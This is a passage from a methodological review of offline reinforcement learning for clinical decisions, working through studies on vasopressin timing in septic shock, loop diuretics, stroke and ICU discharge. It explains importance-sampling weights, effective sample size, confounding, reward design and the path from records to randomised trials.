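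The study's practical conclusion is sounder than its explanation. Even the original gain was only about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale. Rhee compared five types of algorithm under a common reward, and none showed a clear improvement. A sequential method also had little to exploit, because 98.3% of the patient variables barely changed between the two decisions. The p-value of 0.0002 was not strong evidence of benefit, because it came from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients.

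### Timing vasopressin in septic shock

A stronger recent case is OVISS, which Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) published in *JAMA* as *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They studied the narrow question of when clinicians should add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the algorithm chose only whether to start vasopressin.

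The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, compared with the 31% who received it from clinicians. Patients would also have started vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37.

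A single decision to start a drug is easier to evaluate than repeated choices among 25 treatments. Before the rule recommends vasopressin, most patients match it by not receiving the drug, and each such hour changes their weight only slightly. Matching patients are lost mainly at the hour when the rule would start the drug. If clinicians started vasopressin for 5% of patients at that hour, about 440 of the 8,884 patients for whom the rule recommended it would match. But the rule also differs greatly from clinical practice. At least 5,698 of the 10,217 patients never received vasopressin when the rule would have given it to them, so their records provide little evidence about the drug's effects.

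By weighted importance sampling, the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). What 31 points mean for patients depends on the reward, whose weights appear in The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive-care research:

- minus 20 points for death, in the last hour of the record
- 1 point for every hour survived
- 3 points if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours
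- 1 point each for a fall in lactate, a recovery of low blood pressure and a fall in the norepinephrine dose over the next few hours

If the 31 points are on this scale, fewer deaths cannot directly account for most of them. About 41% of the outside patients died in hospital, so preventing every death would remove at most about 8 penalty points per patient on average. The rest would have to come from longer records or better measurements.

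A longer record can earn more reward even when the patient does worse. The record ends when a patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. Without discounting, a patient who recovers and leaves the record after 30 hours collects 30 points for survival. One who stays in shock for 120 hours and then dies collects 100 points, 120 for survival minus 20 for death. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 26 and 64, so the patient who dies still scores higher. The Bottom Line gives a similar example, in which a patient who moves to a ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44 hours.

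The reward can also count one improvement several times. A lasting fall in the SOFA score at hour 10 can earn 3 points at each of the six preceding hours, because the reward covers changes over the next six hours. The total of 18 points is almost as large as the penalty for death. According to The Bottom Line, the learned policy no longer had a higher estimated reward when the researchers weighted the non-mortality parts of the reward equally, so its apparent advantage depended on weights that had no clear clinical basis.

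The separate analysis of mortality partly avoids this problem because it measures deaths directly. Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether clinicians had acted as the rule recommended in each block of time, then related this to death in hospital, adjusting for treatment decisions that depended on the patient's changing condition. Agreement with the rule was associated with 0.81 times the odds of death (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91), and the result was consistent across the three outside databases. If mortality were 41% when care differed from the rule, it would be about 36% when care agreed with it.

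This is better evidence than a higher reward, but it does not estimate how many patients would die if hospitals adopted the rule. It compares care that matched the rule with care that did not, and the reward still determined what counted as a match.

Confounding could also explain some of the association. Clinicians may withhold vasopressin from patients whose families have limited treatment, and clinicians who start it early may also be quicker to treat the source of infection. The data did not include the source of infection or how soon clinicians controlled it. The most obvious kind of confounding would bias the results against the rule, since clinicians tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, which should make the drug look harmful.

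The researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46. To explain the whole result, an unmeasured factor would need to be associated with both treatment and death by about that ratio, beyond the factors already adjusted for. The E-value for the end of the interval nearest to no effect is about 1.27. An unrecorded difference of that size is quite possible in septic shock.

They also ran two tests for a false association, and neither found one. In the first, they checked whether following the rule predicted death in odd rather than even blocks of time. This test has little power to detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both kinds of block. In the second, they replaced the rule with starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. This test is more informative, because confounding that favoured early treatment in general should have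 made this simple rule look good too.

Randomised trials suggest a smaller effect. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, gives a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. A fall in mortality from 41% to 36% would be a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside that interval. The guide describes the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected, but notes that choosing the right patients and the right time might explain it.

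Starting vasopressin early has not, by itself, clearly improved survival. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that patients in the VANISH trial started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, slightly lower than the rule's median. The Bottom Line lists VANISH among the trials that found no significant reduction in deaths. If the rule does save lives, the benefit probably comes from choosing which patients to treat early.

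### Does a policy transfer to another hospital?

OVISS also offers some evidence on transfer between settings. Its rule, trained in California, varied much less across databases than clinical practice did. It recommended vasopressin for 87% to 89% of patients in each outside database, while clinicians gave it to between 20% and 47%. Clinicians at the Pittsburgh hospitals started the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.6 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.14 in California.

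Stable recommendations can still be wrong, particularly if hospitals record their patients differently. Mechanical ventilation is one of the rule's inputs, and 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were recorded as being on a ventilator at the onset of shock, compared with only 1% of those in MIMIC-IV. A difference that large probably reflects record-keeping as well as illness. The rule could then wrongly separate similar patients, or group dissimilar ones, because their hospitals' databases differ.

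The AI Clinician's developers found more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in the external database. Errors in translating these labels would affect both the recommended treatments and the estimate of their value.

### Prospective tests

Only a test on new patients can show whether a policy improves care, but just three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had run one. A trial of a decision-support system also shows how clinicians respond to a recommendation, which past records do not contain. They may follow it only when they already agree, or may change other parts of the patient's treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) address this question for sepsis in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

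A large trial is testing the general idea behind the OVISS rule, though not the rule itself. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates, in randomised order, between advice to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and advice to start it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

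The trial enrols all adults with septic shock at these hospitals, so its results will not depend on a small group whose past treatment matched a policy. The two thresholds lie on either side of the median doses at which the OVISS rule and the clinicians started vasopressin. Lower mortality with the 0.1 threshold would support starting vasopressin earlier. To show that an algorithm can time the drug better than a fixed threshold, a trial would have to compare the two.

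## How can a study be designed so that its data can answer its question?

The VASSPR researchers chose a question and then arranged for patients to receive both treatments. Researchers who use past records can't arrange treatments, but they can choose a question that the records include enough patients to answer, and they can check this before training any policy.

### Choosing the question

A question suits past records if it involves few decisions and few alternatives, and if doctors treat similar patients differently for reasons unrelated to the patients' chances of recovery, such as habit or training. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies a question of this kind. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, and doctors give them to breathless patients with fluid in the lungs.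 Doctors differ widely on when to start and stop them. The study used 36,570 admissions to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in which the patient needed oxygen on the first day. The only decision was whether to give a loop diuretic on each day, for up to eight days.

The study's time step follows the doctors' schedule. Each day in the data began at 6 a.m., just before the ward rounds when doctors make most decisions. The researchers assumed that each decision relied on the previous day's measurements.

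The size of the test set limits how far a policy can depart from clinicians' practice and still be evaluated precisely. In these data, the test set had 6,805 admissions with a mortality of 6.2%. A margin of error of 1 percentage point requires an effective sample of about 2,230, so the average squared weight can be at most about 3. Over eight independent decisions, a deterministic policy stays within that limit only if clinicians agree with it at least 87% of the time. If the policy departs further than that, the researchers need more patients, fewer decisions or a different question.

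Frequent outcomes also help. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* that chronic disease suits reinforcement learning better than intensive care does. A patient with diabetes or high blood pressure faces dozens to hundreds of decisions a year, and regular measurements show whether treatment is working. But having many decisions helps only if the evaluation can attribute each result to the last few. If each decision had a 95% chance of matching a deterministic policy, fewer than 1% of patients would match it on all 100 of their decisions. Scoring each change of drug by the blood pressure two months later involves only the decisions made in those two months.

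Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, drew their evidence from simulated patients. Ordinary offline learning did worse than the simulated clinicians. It did better only when the researchers gave more weight to decisions by more capable clinicians, so studies of chronic disease still need careful design.

### The loop-diuretic study step by step

Lee and colleagues worked in five steps:

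1. They split the 29,765 admissions from 2015 to 2018 into training and validation sets in ten different random ways.
2. They used a neural network to condense 243 features of each patient-day, then clustered the results into states. They tried between 20 and 160 states and settled on 60.
3. They estimated the behaviour policy as the share of patient-days in each state on which clinicians gave a diuretic.
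4. They trained policies under constraints that discourage rarely chosen treatments and poorly known states. They chose the settings that did best across all ten splits, subject to a minimum effective sample, and retrained on all 29,765 admissions.
5. They evaluated the resulting policy on the 6,805 admissions from 2019.

The fourth step also included a rule for leaving decisions to clinicians. In 36 of the 60 states, the model predicted little difference between treating and not treating, so the policy copied the clinicians' probabilities. In another 22, the policy recommended what clinicians usually did. In the other two, it always gave a diuretic, while clinicians gave one about a third of the time.

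The policy deferred to clinicians in all but 24 states, and its effective sample was 3,168, or 47% of the test set. In those 24 states, clinicians had done something other than what the policy recommended on 3,858 patient-days, or 0.57 per admission. Without the rule for deferring to clinicians, every policy had an effective sample below 10% of the validation set.

Estimated mortality was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under clinicians, a reduction of 0.52 points (95% interval −0.03 to 1.05). Lee and colleagues call this significant on a one-sided test, but the interval includes zero. Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through either of the two unusual states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, and the interval for the reduction was 0.38 to 2.75 points. The effective sample there was 550, so the result is roughly like seeing 12 deaths where 21 were expected.

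Nearly all of the gain comes from those two states, since 1.58% of 2,152 is 34 deaths and 0.52% of 6,805 is 35. The finding therefore depends on whether treated and untreated patients in those states were alike. In one of them, BNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart) averaged 540 with a standard deviation of 961, so the state included very different patients. If doctors gave diuretics mainly to those with high BNP, the clustering hid a recorded difference between treated and untreated patients. Hiding that difference would also make the effective sample look larger than it should.

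The researchers tested their model of clinicians' behaviour with a check that could not fail. They compared the model's estimated mortality with the recorded mortality, and both were 6.2%. Evaluating the behaviour policy against itself gives every patient a weight of 1, so the estimate equals the recorded average even if the model is wrong. Pei and colleagues point out the same identity in their sepsis results. Checking the model's calibration could reveal errors that this comparison cannot.

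### Staying close to practice

Besides deferring to clinicians, a policy can stay close to practice by ruling out some treatments and leaving the rest open. Suppose clinicians divide similar patients among three doses in the proportions 40%, 35% and 25%. A policy that always gives the first dose has an average squared ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. For a policy that rules out only the third dose and otherwise keeps the clinicians' proportions, the average is 1/0.75, or 1.33. After five decisions, 3,855 patients would give an effective sample of about 39 for the first policy and 915 for the second. Past records are therefore much better suited to finding a dose to avoid than to finding the best dose.

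Researchers can also dilute the new policy. For their second hospital, Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the behaviour policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_b(a\mid s) + \lambda\,\pi_e(a\mid s)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the new policy's share, from 0 (clinicians' care) to 1 (the new policy alone). If $\rho$ is the undiluted policy's ratio for a treatment, the mixture's ratio is $1+\lambda(\rho-1)$. Because $\rho$ averages 1, the mixture's average squared ratio is

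$$1+\lambda^2(m-1)$$

where $m$ is the average squared ratio of the undiluted policy. Halving the share therefore cuts the excess over 1 to a quarter.

The next table applies this to a deterministic policy with 70% agreement, 13 independent decisions and 3,855 patients. The calculation assumes that the full policy would lower mortality from 21% to 17%, and that a diluted version would achieve a proportional share of that reduction. The margin is for the difference in mortality between the policy and clinicians' care on the same patients, assuming that the weights are unrelated to the outcome.

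| Share of new policy | Recommended treatment given | Effective sample | Gain in mortality | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37 | 4.0 points | ±13.0 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 165 | 3.2 | ±6.1 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 597 | 2.4 | ±3.0 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 1,628 | 1.6 | ±1.5 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 3,091 | 0.8 | ±0.6 |

A floor of 10% of patients, or 386, would allow a share of 0.6, at which the margin is still larger than the gain. At a share of 0.4 the two are about equal, so the study would have roughly an even chance of detecting the gain. The floor makes the estimate more stable but doesn't ensure that the study can answer its question.

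Pei and colleagues chose the share without looking at outcomes, so they could not favour one that happened to give good results. Within each training set, they held back 15% of patients, tried nine shares from 0 to 1, and kept the largest share at which all five versions of their language-model policy met the 10% limits on effective sample size and on any one patient's weight. They also required an effective sample of at least 10 patients. This was the stricter minimum, because with 571 patients and three-fold cross-validation, each held-back group had about 57 patients. They also lowered the share in individual states where needed to keep every ratio between 1/20 and 20.

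However, the estimate then describes a weaker policy. A share of 0.6 is like a ward where the doctor follows either the new policy or usual practice, chosen at random for each decision. The proportional gain in the table is also an assumption. If a treatment plan works only when doctors follow all of it, a diluted version may bring no benefit. At the second hospital, diluted random dosing had the same estimated value as the clinicians' care, 0.330. Random vasopressor doses would surely harm patients in shock, so the constraint had probably removed most of the difference that the evaluation was meant to measure.

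Some researchers would accept a poorly supported estimate as a source of ideas for trials. A study limited to what clinicians already do will never find a treatment they have overlooked, and a trial can test a policy that can't be evaluated from records. Zhao similarly regards a retrospective result as an early finding, useful for spotting promising patterns and discarding policies with little support.

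This is reasonable when the researchers label the result as a hypothesis. But trials are expensive, and a policy that scored well because a few patients happened to do well is no better a candidate than many others. Rhee, for example, suggests a trial in patients with more severe strokes, because the estimated treatment effect was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones. But Rhee found no such gradient when looking at recurrent strokes directly, which weakens the case for the trial. Researchers could report a policy close to current practice with its estimate, and separately list ideas that depart further from practice, giving a medical reason for each and making no claim about their value.

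### Settling the reward in advance

Researchers should specify the reward in a written protocol before training a policy, and clinicians and patients should help choose it. Lee and colleagues had no formal protocol and involved no patients. Their reward counted only whether patients died by discharge or the eighth day, so it would miss any kidney injury that did not kill the patient by then. This matters because the two states in which their policy gave more diuretic contained patients with signs of mild kidney impairment, and poor use of diuretics is associated with kidney injury.

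Researchers may train policies under several rewards to see how much the recommendations change, but they should judge every policy by the same outcomes. With importance sampling this takes little extra work, because the same weights can be used for any recorded outcome of a policy. A study could list deaths, kidney injury and days in hospital for each policy, along with the policy's effective sample size.

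The common outcome has to include any events the policy could shift elsewhere. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* reports mortality and length of stay separately, using 82,480 admissions from MIMIC-IV. One of its rules discharges any patient without a warning sign of organ failure. Compared with usual care, this rule was estimated to lower deaths in intensive care from 6.2% to 3.6% but raise deaths after discharge from 12.9% to 14.4%. Counting only deaths in intensive care would have more than doubled the apparent benefit.

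### What reviewers need to see

A report should give the effective sample size, the largest share of the weight carried by any one patient, and the severity and length of stay of the most heavily weighted patients. Zhao also asks for the share of decisions that lack reliable support and a list of the policies that the researchers rejected.

A high overall number of matches can hide a complete lack of overlap for one type of decision. The discharge study also tested a strict rule under which patients leave intensive care only after meeting 15 criteria. For both this rule and the warning-sign rule, more than 10,000 patients matched, and clinicians agreed with about 60% of decisions. The researchers then counted decisions to keep and to discharge separately and found that no discharges matched the strict rule, so all its matches were patients whom the clinicians had kept. For the warning-sign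 rule, 3,476 discharges matched in the first 12 hours and fewer than ten at each later step.

The researchers' simulation model still estimated 86% mortality and an average stay of 41 days under the strict rule. For the warning-sign rule, it estimated a reduction of 1.2 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Reviewers should therefore ask for match counts for each treatment that a policy changes.

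A naive baseline raises further doubt about that reduction. Discharging everyone on the third day, whatever their condition, had an estimated mortality of 17.4%, compared with 18.0% for the warning-sign rule and 19.1% for usual care. Taking patients off ventilators and out of intensive care on a fixed day is very unlikely to save lives, so a model that scores this rule best is poor evidence for any of the other rules.

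Rhee has turned such advice into a six-step checklist:

| Step | What to check | Rhee's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitted Q-evaluation | Don't rely on the learning algorithm's own estimate if it is at least twice as high |
| 2 | Effective sample size | At least 10% of patients for importance sampling |
| 3 | Unmeasured confounding | An E-value, treated as necessary but not sufficient |
| 4 | Severity of illness in the reward | The gain should survive subtracting each patient's predicted outcome |
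| 5 | Other causal methods | They should agree with the result |
| 6 | Subgroups | Treat differences as hypotheses unless they are stable |

The list covers the right subjects, but nobody has tested its thresholds. Rhee derived them from one Korean registry and leaves outside validation to future work. Step 3 also miscalculates the E-value, which should not grow just because a study is larger. Rhee calculates it from the gain divided by its standard error, so it mostly restates the p-value. With four times as many patients and the same gain, the standard error would roughly halve, and the reported E-value of 18 would rise to about 178.

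### Reading individual patients' records

Statistics can miss errors that a doctor would notice at once. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. They selected cases where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and cases where the model predicted a much better outcome than the patient had. They then simulated each patient's course under the policy and compared it with the clinical notes.

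The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors and were removing excess fluid. The policy recommended restarting both at substantial doses. Clinicians had chosen that treatment in only 6 of the 632 times her state occurred in the training data, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 13 died. At that death rate, six patients would all survive 60% of the time, so the records gave almost no reason to prefer the rare treatment.

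The second patient died after doctors found advanced lung cancer and he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. In every simulated course, he was alive at 90 days, although fluids and vasopressors could not have treated the cancer.

Ji and colleagues looked for the same faults across the whole dataset, because two extreme cases prove little by themselves. In the 100 states where clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment least often, they had chosen it about six times per state on average. These states made up 26% of the training data. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations was therefore far too low to restrict the policy to well-tested treatments. In the simulations, 53% of surviving patients also left intensive care while still on vasopressors, compared with 5% in the records.

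The researchers traced part of this to the AI Clinician's code, which cut long stays off after 20 steps and moved the patient straight to survival or death. The model therefore learned that a critically ill patient's stay might end at any moment.

Reviewers may reject a good policy because it looks unfamiliar, so their objections should also be checked against the data. The method also requires a model that can simulate patients. For importance sampling, doctors could instead read the notes of the ten most heavily weighted patients and judge whether the treatment contributed to their recovery.

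### From records to a trial

Zhao arranges the process as an "evidence ladder" with six steps: formulating the problem, checking what the data can identify, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after adoption. Researchers check overlap and confounding before they train a policy, which keeps them from spending months on one they cannot evaluate with the records. The ladder comes from a narrative review, and nobody has tested whether studies that follow it succeed more often.

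After tests on records from other hospitals and later years, the next stage is silent testing, in which the system runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its recommendations. This shows whether measurements arrive in time and how often the recommendations would differ from doctors' decisions. For the loop-diuretic policy, they would differ about once every two admissions. Silent testing cannot show benefit, because nobody's treatment changes. Clinicians then use the system on a limited scale and are free to overrule it, which shows how they respond to its recommendations. Finally, a randomised trial measures the effect on patients.

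Past records can make that trial much smaller by helping to identify which patients to enrol. A trial with 80% power would need about 35,000 people in each group to confirm a fall in mortality from 6.2% to 5.7% among all patients like those in the loop-diuretic study. If it enrolled only patients who reached one of the two unusual states, and mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2% as estimated, about 1,800 in each group would be enough. If the true benefit were half that size, it would need about 8,000 in each. Michigan Medicine had 2,152 such admissions in 2019, so several hospitals of that size could together recruit enough patients within a few years.
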